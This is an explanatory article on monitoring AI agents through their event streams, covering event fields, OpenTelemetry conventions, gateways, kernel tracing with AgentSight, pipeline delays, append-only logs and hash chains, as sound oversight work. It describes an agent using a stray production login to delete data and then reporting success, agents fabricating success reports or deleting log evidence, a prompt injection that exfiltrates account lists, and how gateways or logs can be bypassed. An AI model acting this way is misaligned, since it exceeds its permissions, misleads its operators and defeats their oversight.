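# Monitoring and interrupting AI agents through their event streams

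## Agents, events and interruptions: the basic terms

An AI agent is a trained model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and receive the results. Companies use agents mainly to write and repair software, and increasingly to search records, answer customers and handle payments. A job can take from a few seconds to many hours, and for most of that time nobody is typing instructions. As the agent works, it leaves a stream of records, such as the file it opened, the command it ran or the error it met. Monitoring an agent means reading that stream while the agent is working. An interruption is any pause, redirection or stop that comes from outside the agent.

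Much of the vocabulary comes from software operations, where engineers have monitored servers through logs for decades. A server runs code written in advance, but an agent's next step depends on text that the model generates during the run. The people overseeing an agent therefore often learn what it will do only shortly before it acts.

### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, reads the reply, carries out any tool call it contains and sends back the result. The model then proposes its next action. This loop continues until a reply contains an answer and no tool call, or until something outside the agent stops it.

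*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source harness whose central routine fits on a page. At each step, the routine sends the model the standing instructions and every earlier action with its result. It then classifies the reply as a shell command, Python code, a browser action, a message to the user, or a signal that the work is finished. A separate component runs commands and code inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and returns the output. Wang and colleagues call the accumulated history the event stream, which includes the user's instructions and feedback as well as the agent's own actions.

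*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sample of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. It divides each session into turns, which run from a user's message to the agent's final response, and each turn into steps, which are single model calls or tool calls. There were 761 million model calls and 775 million tool calls. The agent's loop triggered 87% of the model calls without a new message from the user.

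The median turn lasted 63 seconds and contained about four tool calls; one turn in ten lasted longer than six and a half minutes. Within a turn, the median model call took 5.3 seconds and the median tool call 166 milliseconds. The model spends most of the turn producing text. An ordinary tool call is usually over before a person could react to it, so a stop can prevent the call only by arriving before it begins.

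The history the model reads can also differ from the one a person needs. On long jobs, the harness shortens the text it sends to the model by summarising or dropping older messages. Liu and colleagues found such shortening in 7.8% of sessions, and the median instance removed 73% of the text. A complete record therefore has to be kept outside the model's input.

### A constructed example

An event is a time-stamped record of something the agent, a tool, a user or the harness did. An event stream is the sequence of events from one or more agents, available while the work is still going on.

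In this made-up example, a company has a staging database, where engineers test changes, and a production database, which holds real customer data. An engineer tells a coding agent to delete old test records from the staging database. The harness writes an event when each step begins and adds the outcome when the step ends. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Event | Time | Kind | What happens |
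|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | User message | The engineer asks the agent to delete old test records from the staging database |
| 2 | 0:05 | Model call | Proposes to connect to the staging database |
| 3 | 0:15 | Tool call | Tries to connect; the attempt ends in an error after two minutes |
| 4 | 2:20 | Model call | Proposes to look for other login details |
| 5 | 2:35 | Tool call | Searches the project's files and finds a configuration file |
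| 6 | 2:55 | Model call | Proposes to read the configuration file |
| 7 | 3:10 | Tool call | Reads the configuration file, which also holds a production password |
| 8 | 3:15 | Model call | Proposes to connect with a login from the file |
| 9 | 3:40 | Tool call | Connects to the production database |
| 10 | 3:45 | Model call | Proposes a delete command |
| 11 | 4:05 | Tool call | Sends the delete command to the production database |
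| 12 | 4:20 | Model call | Tells the engineer that the old test records are gone |

An ordinary agent with no malicious intent could make this mistake. Its first login failed, so it looked for another and picked the wrong entry from a file that listed two. Event 7 is a reasonable step for an agent that needs a login. The first clearly unwanted action is event 9, and the delete command follows 25 seconds later. The engineer asked the agent to connect to a database and delete records, so only the address of the database shows that events 9 and 11 are wrong. For privacy, the Copilot data include the names of tools and whether each call succeeded but not the content of commands, so event 9 would look like any other successful command.

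Engineers arrange events in a few standard forms, including spans and traces. A span is a record of an operation with a start, an end and a parent operation. The failed connection in event 3 is a span of about two minutes, and its parent is the whole task. A trace is all the spans of one task, joined into a tree. The tree is useful when one agent hands part of a job to another. The second agent's steps are attached to the step that started them, so a reader can work back from a bad action to the request behind it.

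A metric is a number computed from many events, such as errors per minute or spending per hour. Metrics let people watch hundreds of agents at a glance, but a metric can look normal while an agent is doing harm. In the example, the only error is the harmless one in event 3. Every later step succeeds, including the delete command, so a chart of errors per minute would fall to zero, as if the problem had gone away.

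The operator is the person who watches the agent and may interrupt it. The operator can be the engineer who set the task or a colleague on duty who looks after agents that other people started. A monitor is a rule, statistical test or model that reads events and raises alerts, usually for an operator.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

An operator can come into the loop before each action, during the work or after it.

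Under step-by-step approval, the harness holds every tool call until the operator approves it. This was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. Approval is the only one of these arrangements in which an unwanted action cannot happen without a person's consent, and it takes the most operator time. The database task would produce five requests, adding 50 seconds if the engineer took ten seconds over each. At that pace, approving a turn with 21 tool calls, the 90th percentile that Liu and colleagues found, would take three and a half minutes.

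Ten seconds is also optimistic because it assumes the user is present. In the median Copilot session with more than one turn, 80% of the time passed between turns, while the agent waited for its user. Users may well be away when the agent requests approval, too.

Approving an agent's steps also takes attention, which is harder to measure in seconds. Willison, a software developer who writes a weblog about language models, calls this problem confirmation fatigue, and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour. His examples of accidents to prevent include clearing a production database. Anthropic's figures suggest that people approve a smaller share of steps as tasks get harder. On its public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Anthropic suggests that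 this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and partly because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to grant more freedom.

In the second arrangement, the agent runs while an operator, a monitor or both read the stream, ready to interrupt. The agent never waits, so the work is delayed only if somebody interrupts. Time to detect is the delay from the first unwanted action to the alert, and time to stop is the delay from the alert to the agent's last effect. In the example, the two delays together have to fit into the 25 seconds between event 9 and event 11. An alert at event 7 would give the operator 55 seconds, but the agent has done nothing wrong at that point, and people would soon learn to ignore alerts if every file containing a password triggered one.

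Watching an agent requires fewer decisions than approving its actions, but it requires steadier attention, which is harder to give when one person runs several agents. Experiments are needed to show how well people sustain it. Software can do part of the reading, but this adds computing costs. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that Anthropic's real-time checks on model outputs at first added 23% to computing costs. The company cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

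In the third arrangement, somebody reads the record after the agent has finished. The reader can judge the trajectory (the whole sequence of the agent's steps on a task) knowing the outcome, and can do so at a convenient time or for only a sample of tasks. This doesn't slow the agent. But the engineer in the example would learn of event 11 only after the command had gone out, and only if they checked the record despite the reassuring message in event 12. Such a delay can be harmful. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

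Later review is good enough when people can undo mistakes, and apparently they usually can. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible; a typical example is an email to a customer. This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the company could not tell which actions were only simulated. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts the tool call doesn't show, such as whether a deleted table was backed up.

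People mix these arrangements, and the mix changes with practice. New Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching them, which seems plausible, although the data measure interruptions, not how closely users were watching. For the database task, a mixed arrangement might let the agent read files freely and require approval only for delete commands. The engineer would then review one request instead of five. That request would have to name the database, though, because the engineer already expects a command to delete old test records.

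The company should have made the production database unreachable for the agent in the first place, and one could object that monitoring therefore treats the wrong problem. Srikumar and Nguyen discuss this objection and answer that constraints work against failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring is for failures nobody predicted. A production password left in a project file is a fair example of an unpredicted failure.

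### Longer runs and more powerful tools

The case for monitoring agents while they work has become stronger because some now run for much longer. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex, the company's coding agent, ran for about 25 hours without a break.

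People also run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex worked for each OpenAI employee on an average day, adding up turns that overlapped. In June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working 24 hours a day, and had risen by nearly 88% since early April. OpenAI is an extreme case because its staff know the product and have unlimited use. Totals outside the company were much lower, but more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

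The jobs given to agents have grown. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 70.2% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take a person more than eight hours. A model made these estimates, which OpenAI treats only as a rough indication of direction, and they do not measure how long the agent runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, by OpenAI's count, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

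In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, however, Kharazian (2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. He reasoned that agents working without people would keep going at weekends. Among businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. These figures are better evidence that employees start AI use than that they supervise it, because an agent launched on a Tuesday morning does its work in office hours whether or not anyone reads its events.

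What agents can do in that time has also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because Stein could not see whether agents ever called the tools, and counted each download of a package as one use of every tool in it.

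Records of actual tool calls are more mixed, at least for coding. Reading files accounted for 35% of the Copilot agent's tool calls in June 2026, terminal commands for 17% and text replacement for about 10%. An agent that reads a lot before it changes anything gives an operator some warning, as events 5 and 7 do. Terminal commands are harder to judge because the same tool can list the contents of a folder or empty a database, and an operator has to read the command to know which.

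## Choosing which events to record and where to capture them

Before an agent starts, a company has to decide what each event will contain and which program will write it. If an event leaves out the command or the agent's identity, running the agent again will not reliably recover the missing detail, because a model can take different steps when given the same instructions.

### The fields of an event

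The table fills in ten fields for event 9 of the database example, the connection to the production database, with made-up names and numbers.

| Field | The operator's question | Event 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did this start, and is it over? | Started at 3:40, connected at 3:41 |
| Agent and session | Which running agent needs stopping? | Coding agent, session 58 |
| Parent event | What led to this step? | The task in event 1; the model call in event 8 proposed it |
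| Responsible person | Who can explain or correct the task? | The engineer who wrote event 1; nobody approved this call |
| Action | What did the agent do? | Opened a database connection |
| Target | What did it act on? | Customer database, production |
| Arguments | What were the exact details? | Server address and login name, with the password removed |
| Result | Did it take effect? | Success; the connection is still open |
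| Permission used | What allowed this, and what can the operator revoke? | A production login from the file in event 7, which nobody issued to this agent |
| Model version | Could other agents do the same? | Model release 4.2, harness release 118 |

Only the target, the arguments and the permission show the mistake, and the target and the permission are also the hardest fields to fill. If the agent typed a command containing a variable such as DATABASE_URL, a harness that copies the command records the variable's name instead of the database's address. Somebody has to write code that looks up the address and labels it "production". The permission field needs a list of the logins the company has issued to agents, because otherwise nobody can tell from the record that a login was meant for another program.

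The parent field holds two links, one to the task an event belongs to and one to the event that led to it. In a trace, the parent of event 9 is the whole task, but an operator who wants to know why the agent connected needs event 8. The order of events usually makes this obvious when one agent does one thing at a time, but not when a harness runs several tool calls at once. The name of the responsible person can also get lost when agents hand work to each other, unless each agent passes it on.

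### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If every harness had its own names for these fields, a company with three kinds of agent would need three versions of each monitoring rule. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies a common format for traces, metrics and logs, and many companies already use it for their servers. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of spans and of their attributes (the labelled values attached to a span).

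OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for model calls whose name is the operation, such as "chat", followed by the model's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Event 8 would become a chat span, with attributes for the provider, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). Event 9 would become an "execute_tool" span with the tool's name and, optionally, its arguments and result. Both would sit under an "invoke_agent" span for the whole task.

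Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, uses the same names and advises developers to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to its parent span. In the database example, the harmless failed login would then mark the whole task with an error.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI part in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider, 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. In May 2026, this part still had "Development" status, so its names may change again. To avoid sudden breaks, OpenTelemetry asks software on release 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default. A company can therefore have old and new names in one event stream, and a rule that checks only for the new name would silently skip every agent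 that uses the old one.

Some of the information an operator needs has no standard field. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how fresh the agent's stored memories were. None of the changes on Greptime's list adds a field for the responsible person or the permission used. Companies can define their own attributes for these, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

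### Capturing events in the harness, at a gateway or in the operating system

The harness is the easiest place to start because it already handles the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool calls. It can link event 9 to event 8 without guesswork and record which older messages it has dropped from the model's input. But when a tool starts another program, the harness can't directly observe what that program does. If the agent ran cleanup.sh, the harness would record the script's name and output but not the connections it opened. This is a large gap for coding agents, which rely heavily on terminal commands.

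An agent may also be able to alter what the harness records. Many coding agents run on the engineer's own computer with the engineer's permissions, which can include editing the harness's settings and log files. Steinder and Franke cite research in which agents under pressure fabricated reports of success or deleted log evidence, and they call for an audit record that agents cannot modify. Sending events promptly to another machine and running the agent under a separate account both help protect the record.

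A gateway is a server through which a company routes the model calls and tool calls of many agents. It gives the company a single record of agents that run on different harnesses, and it can also refuse calls. Cloud operators have long used such intermediaries between services, but an agent's request can be well formed and still be a mistake. In Steinder and Franke's example, an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard, which matches every record. Steinder and Franke want gateways to classify calls by whether they can be undone, and to block irreversible ones that lack higher authorisation.

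A gateway on a separate machine is hard for an agent to tamper with but may be easy to bypass. In the database example, the gateway would record the model's proposal in event 8. If the agent then connected with an ordinary command-line program, event 9 would never pass through the gateway. The company can prevent this by blocking direct connections and keeping the logins on the gateway, where the agent can't get them. If an agent finds a production password in a project file, the company hasn't secured its logins this way.

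Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start processes, open files and make network connections. A recorder in the kernel therefore captures the connection in event 9 even when a script makes it. But the entry contains little more than a process number and a network address, and doesn't show the task or the reason for the connection. Tools that run on somebody else's server appear only as network traffic. An ordinary agent cannot switch the recorder off, although one with administrator rights might be able to.

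Because the records have different weaknesses, a company benefits from comparing them. For example, if the kernel's record shows a network connection and the harness's record has no matching tool call, the connection is worth investigating even if it looks harmless on its own.

### AgentSight

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to link an agent's system-level actions to the model's text without changing the harness. Their program uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they will terminate and are memory-safe.

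AgentSight copies the model's prompts and replies in readable form by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. Other probes record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to a network. A filter in the kernel keeps events from the agent's process and all its descendants and discards the rest.

A separate program then works out which reply led to which action. It traces which process started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply reappear in the action. The time window helps with quick tool calls, but if a script deletes something two minutes after it starts, the program can link the deletion to the reply only through the script's parent processes and the matching text. A second language model reads the linked record and writes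 an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three case studies. In the first, they asked a coding agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task. In the second case, the same model correctly explained why a research agent kept repeating a failed web search. The third involved six coding agents that sometimes blocked each other by locking files.

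These three cases show that the method can work, but because they were selected, they can't be used to estimate its detection rate or false alarm rate. False alarms matter a great deal because agents routinely download files and contact servers when building software.

AgentSight appears to slow an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code three times with AgentSight and three times without it on each of three tasks. Exploring a code repository took 132.3 seconds with AgentSight and 128.0 without it (3.4% more), writing code took 23.6 and 22.5 (4.9%), and compiling took 92.7 and 92.4 (0.4%). The reported overhead of less than 3% is the average across the three tasks. An agent's running time varies from run to run, so with this few runs a difference of four seconds could be partly chance. The figures also leave out the cost of running the second model.

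### How many events to judge together

Steinder and Franke consider it unsettled how much of an agent's record a person or monitor should judge at once, even when the record is complete. They regard a single model call as too small a unit and a full trajectory as expensive. Comparing many trajectories of the same task would require repeat runs, which companies don't have in live use. Faults can also surface late, as in their example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3, with the failure appearing at step 18.

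*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei et al., 2026) describes a scheduling agent whose user wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, and only the order of the calls is wrong. In another example, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. A single event would be enough to reveal this mistake if it included the receipt as well as the status.

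A sample log from the same survey shows how links between events help trace a failure to its cause. One agent checks refund policy and labels a value "reason", but the refund tool requires the label "refund_reason_code". The log records a warning about the mismatch, and a third of a second later the refund call fails. Someone who read only the error might start repairing the refund tool, but the shared trace number links the error to the policy agent.

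For tracing a failure to its source, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, set out a formal definition from earlier research. A trajectory is σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each a is an action and each s is the state of the system. The function f(σ) equals 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and g(σ, i) is the trajectory with action i corrected. Step i is faulty if

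f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

In other words, a step is faulty if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Several steps in the database example meet this definition. At event 8, the model could have chosen the staging login, and at event 10 it could still have noticed the wrong database and gone back. The earliest faulty step is the most useful for understanding the mistake, and the latest shows how long an operator had to prevent the damage. The survey acknowledges that the definition has limits, since the fault may lie in instructions given before the run, and an agent can finish normally with a wrong answer.

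The 2026 survey also includes an experiment on when to intervene. Wang and colleagues ran 32 small tasks, such as processing orders, three times each and planted one bad decision in 72 of the 96 runs. When a repair program acted only after a run had failed, 99% of runs ended in the correct final state, but half of the runs still contained an irreversible unsafe action, such as a change to the wrong order. A monitor that read the trajectory and interrupted the agent during the run raised the share of runs that were both correct and safe from 50% to 85.4%. The remaining failures occurred when the agent did irreversible harm before the monitor's next check.

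The monitor caught all 72 faulty runs and flagged none of the 24 clean ones. It would probably do worse in live work, because the faults were planted and the workflows averaged only eight steps without intervention. Every version of the experiment used the same records, so the results cannot show which fields mattered.

A company can record each step separately, with its links, and still have a monitor judge the trajectory so far before each risky step. Tracing the failure at step 18 back to step 3 also requires a record of memory reads and the date of each memory. Regular snapshots of the agent's files and memory also help with repairs, but they add data to transfer and store.

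### Privacy and secrets in the record

If the harness records the full result of event 7, the production password ends up in the log, where people with no access to the project may be able to read it. Prompts can contain customer data that an engineer pasted in, and a complete log of prompts shows an employer much of what an employee did each day.

Leaving out the content makes the log safer but much less useful. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results unless a company turns on recording for them. With the default settings, an operator would get only a timeline of names, durations and errors, much like the Copilot data.

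A reasonable compromise is to record the target, login name and file path every time, and to remove passwords before the event leaves the harness. The harness can replace each password with a fingerprint computed with a secret key, so an operator could tell that the password in event 9 came from the file in event 7 without learning the password. The full text can go into a separate store with fewer readers and a shorter lifetime. Software that removes secrets will miss some of them, especially in unfamiliar formats, so even the shortened log needs access controls. AgentSight makes removing secrets harder because its probes copy the decrypted text before any such software can process it.

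### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

For some systems, European law will settle part of this trade-off. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from a German engineering association, lists the purposes of these logs: detecting risks and significant changes, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer oversee its use. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

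The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera feed. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not specify which fields to log for other high-risk systems.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and also requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period. A company that wants to delete sensitive logs after a few weeks must first check whether these articles cover those logs.

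High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that deletes old test records would normally fall outside the high-risk category, even if it could do serious damage with a production password.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

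Providers may get more detailed guidance from ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on logging in AI systems. According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft calls for logging during normal operation, automated checks and human interventions, so the record would also show when an operator stepped in. The required contents mostly concern errors, including their severity, any retries and the steps towards recovery, so the failed login in event 3 would get a detailed entry. The draft sets no fixed log format, and companies following it would still have to decide for themselves whether to record the target and permission of a successful call.

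Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, while a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comments. Following prEN 18229-1 is meant to give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry from the earlier comment stage, lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months after publication before the first deadline.

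## Carrying events to the operator in real time

The record of event 9, the connection to the production database, starts in the harness's memory. It is useful only if it reaches an operator or a monitor before the agent sends the delete command (event 11) 25 seconds later. On the way it passes through several programs, most of which hold events for a few seconds to send them in batches.

### From the harness to the operator's screen

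In a typical pipeline, the harness buffers each event in its own memory. From there the event goes to a collector, a separate program that queues events from many machines and forwards them. A processing program converts the events to a common format and writes them to a database, and the operator's screen displays them from there.

OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*, a guide to an open-source monitoring system, recommends how long each stage should wait before sending a partly full batch. The table applies the longest recommended waits to event 9, which starts at 3:40.

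| Stage | Recommended wait | Event 9 moves on by |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer in the harness | 2 to 5 seconds | 3:45 |
| Collector | 5 to 10 seconds | 3:55 |
| Processing program | 0.5 to 2 seconds | 3:57 |

Batching alone can therefore use up 17 of the 25 seconds, before the screen refreshes and anybody reads it. Busy systems deliver events faster because each batch is sent as soon as it is full. A company can also send the riskiest events, such as new database connections, immediately and batch the rest.

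Tracing libraries add another delay because they normally send a span, which includes the operation's duration, only when the operation ends. The operator would not see the failed connection in event 3 for two minutes, and the harness would send the span for a delete command only after the command had run. The harness in the example avoids this by writing a separate event at the start of each step.

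Buffers can also overflow. OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions* gives a default buffer size of 2,048 spans, and the library drops new spans once the buffer is full. If the collector stopped responding, an agent that produces one event every five seconds would take almost three hours to fill this buffer, but a gateway recording 1,000 such agents would fill it in about ten seconds.

When the database is unreachable, the collector keeps trying to send data. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* gives a default limit of five minutes, after which the collector drops the oldest data. If the collector crashes, it loses any queue held in memory, so OpenTelemetry offers a write-ahead log that keeps the queue on disk.

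Retries can create duplicate events. If the database stores a batch but its confirmation gets lost, the collector sends the batch again. Duplicates can also occur when a pipeline feeds several destinations. If the queue for one is full, the others may receive the same data more than once, according to Splunk's *Resiliency and queueing in Ingest Processor*. Duplicates inflate metrics such as spending per hour, and a rule meant to fire after three failed logins could fire after two. If each event has a unique identifier, the database can discard the extra copies.

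### Putting events in order

Events can arrive out of order. If the collector has to resend the batch containing event 9, event 11 might appear on the screen first. Sorting by timestamp fixes this for one agent on one machine, but the clocks on different machines can be out of sync.

Suppose the coding agent hands the deletion to a second agent on another server. The second agent starts deleting two seconds after the request, but its server's clock is four seconds slow, so the deletion is timestamped two seconds before the request. If the events are sorted by timestamp, the deletion comes first, and the second agent seems to have acted on its own initiative.

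The parent identifier corrects the order, because the deletion event has the request as its parent and a request can't come after the action it caused. The two times also show that the clocks differ by at least two seconds. But parent identifiers only order connected events. If two agents edit the same file independently, neither edit is the parent of the other, and an operator needs the file's version history to see which came first.

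Servers normally synchronise their clocks over the network, so an error of four seconds is unusual. It still helps if the collector adds its own timestamp to each event on arrival. If a machine's events regularly seem to arrive before they happened, its clock is fast.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, gives each log entry a position as well as a clock time. Entry 41 comes before entry 42 whatever the clocks show, and if entries 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the operator knows that one is missing. Each agent has its own log, so positions in different logs can't be compared directly. But a message from one agent to another becomes an entry in the receiver's log, which links the two sequences at that point.

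Poor timestamps also limit what investigators can learn afterwards. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) charts more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, using reconstructed timestamps that may be slightly wrong. These timestamps are accurate enough for counting messages per hour, but they may not show which of two agents acted first.

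### The append-only log and replay

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the OpenHands harness around an append-only log, which accepts new entries at the end and never changes old ones. Every message, action and result is saved in its own file with an identifier, a time and a source. A separate file holds the current settings and status.

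After a restart, the harness rebuilds the conversation by replaying the log. If s is the state of the conversation and e is an event, then

sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where f is the rule for updating the state. Replay starts with the empty state s₀ and applies every event in order. It uses the recorded results and doesn't run the commands again, so replaying event 11 deletes nothing. When the harness shortens the text it sends to the model, it adds the summary to the log as a new event and keeps the original messages.

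The OpenHands server also streams each event to the operator's screen over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the screen doesn't have to poll the server for new events. If the connection breaks, the events are still in the log.

To measure how much time the log adds, Wang and colleagues used 39,870 events from 433 conversations in which agents repaired real software bugs. Writing an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Rebuilding the state took 4.1 milliseconds, and full crash recovery, which also searches for actions without a result, took 7.4 milliseconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, recovery took 32.1 milliseconds. The paper's text gives this figure as under 20 milliseconds, which matches only the time for rebuilding the state (18.9 milliseconds).

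Both figures are tiny compared with the several seconds a model call usually takes. If recovery time keeps growing in proportion to the number of events, a 25-hour run with an event every five seconds would take about 1.6 seconds to recover. These measurements used local files, so they exclude the network and batching delays before an event reaches the operator.

Wang and colleagues also compared the old and new versions on live traffic for 15 days. Failures caused by the system itself fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. This is weak evidence that the log reduced failures, because the redesign also removed a network connection between the agent and its tools that had caused most of the old failures.

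Replaying the log can't show whether an action interrupted by a crash was carried out. If the harness crashes just after sending the delete command, the log contains the action but no result, and the database may or may not have executed the command. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe *L3M*, a harness from Amazon that saves each record before the action it authorises begins. They acknowledge that a crash can still occur between an action and the record of its result, because these are separate operations.

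The harness can safely repeat a command that has the same effect when it runs twice, such as deleting all records older than a given date, but not one that emails a customer. LogAct has the agent inspect its environment after a crash, work out how far it got and then finish or reverse the action, but Balakrishnan and colleagues don't guarantee that this restores a clean state. Until someone has checked the outcome, the operator's screen should show it as unknown.

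### How much data a thousand agents produce

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents day and night, and each produces a 4 KB event every five seconds. The size is realistic: the OpenHands conversations took up a median of 380 KB and contained about 92 events on average, or roughly 4 KB per event. The company would then have to carry 200 events a second, and

200 × 4 KB × 86,400 seconds ≈ 69 GB a day.

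This is a manageable amount. The picture changes if the company also stores everything the model reads, because the harness sends the conversation so far with every model call. If half the events are model calls, about the same share as in the Copilot data, and each comes with 400 KB of context, the extra data amount to

100 × 400 KB × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 TB a day.

Most of this data is repeated. If each call adds k kilobytes to the conversation, storing a full copy of it with each of n calls takes k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 kilobytes, while storing each addition once takes kn. For 100 calls that add 4 KB each, the totals are 20.2 MB and 0.4 MB.

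L3M stores only the additions and computes the model's input from them. To reproduce a request exactly, a company would also need the version of the code that assembled it and the short notes that L3M adds for particular models but doesn't log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar design that also caches model and tool replies, so a replay needs no new model calls. When a system stores only changes, one lost record makes every later reconstruction wrong, though saving an occasional full copy limits the damage.

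Sampling reduces the volume further, but it could leave out the one event that mattered. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) suggests random sampling, recording more after an anomaly, and keeping records selectively, but doesn't test these methods. If a company kept every error and a random 10% of successful steps, it would keep the harmless failed login in event 3 of the database example, but it would have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of losing both the production connection and the delete command.

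Keeping full detail only after an alert has a similar problem. An alert at event 9 comes too late to save the text of event 8, in which the model chose the login. The collector can solve this by holding the full detail for a while and discarding it if no alert follows. An hour of full contexts from all 1,000 agents comes to about 144 GB. But the internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours before anyone caught it, so a one-hour store would have lost the first hour.

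The company in this example would do better to keep all the small events and sample only the long contexts. Monitors can read the events before sampling, although that takes more compute.

### Protecting the log against changes

Separate write permissions make it harder for an agent to alter its log. In L3M, only the harness writes the log. LogAct assigns permissions by type of entry, so a program allowed to record results can't also record that an action was approved. An approval in the log then shows that an account with the right permission wrote it, unless someone stole the account's credentials or changed the permissions.

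A hash chain can reveal changes after the fact. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If somebody edits event 9 so that it names the staging database, h₉ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of h₁₂ can therefore tell that something in the first twelve entries has changed. The auditor needs that copy because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain. The company has to keep recent fingerprints on another machine, or sign them with a key that the agent can't reach.

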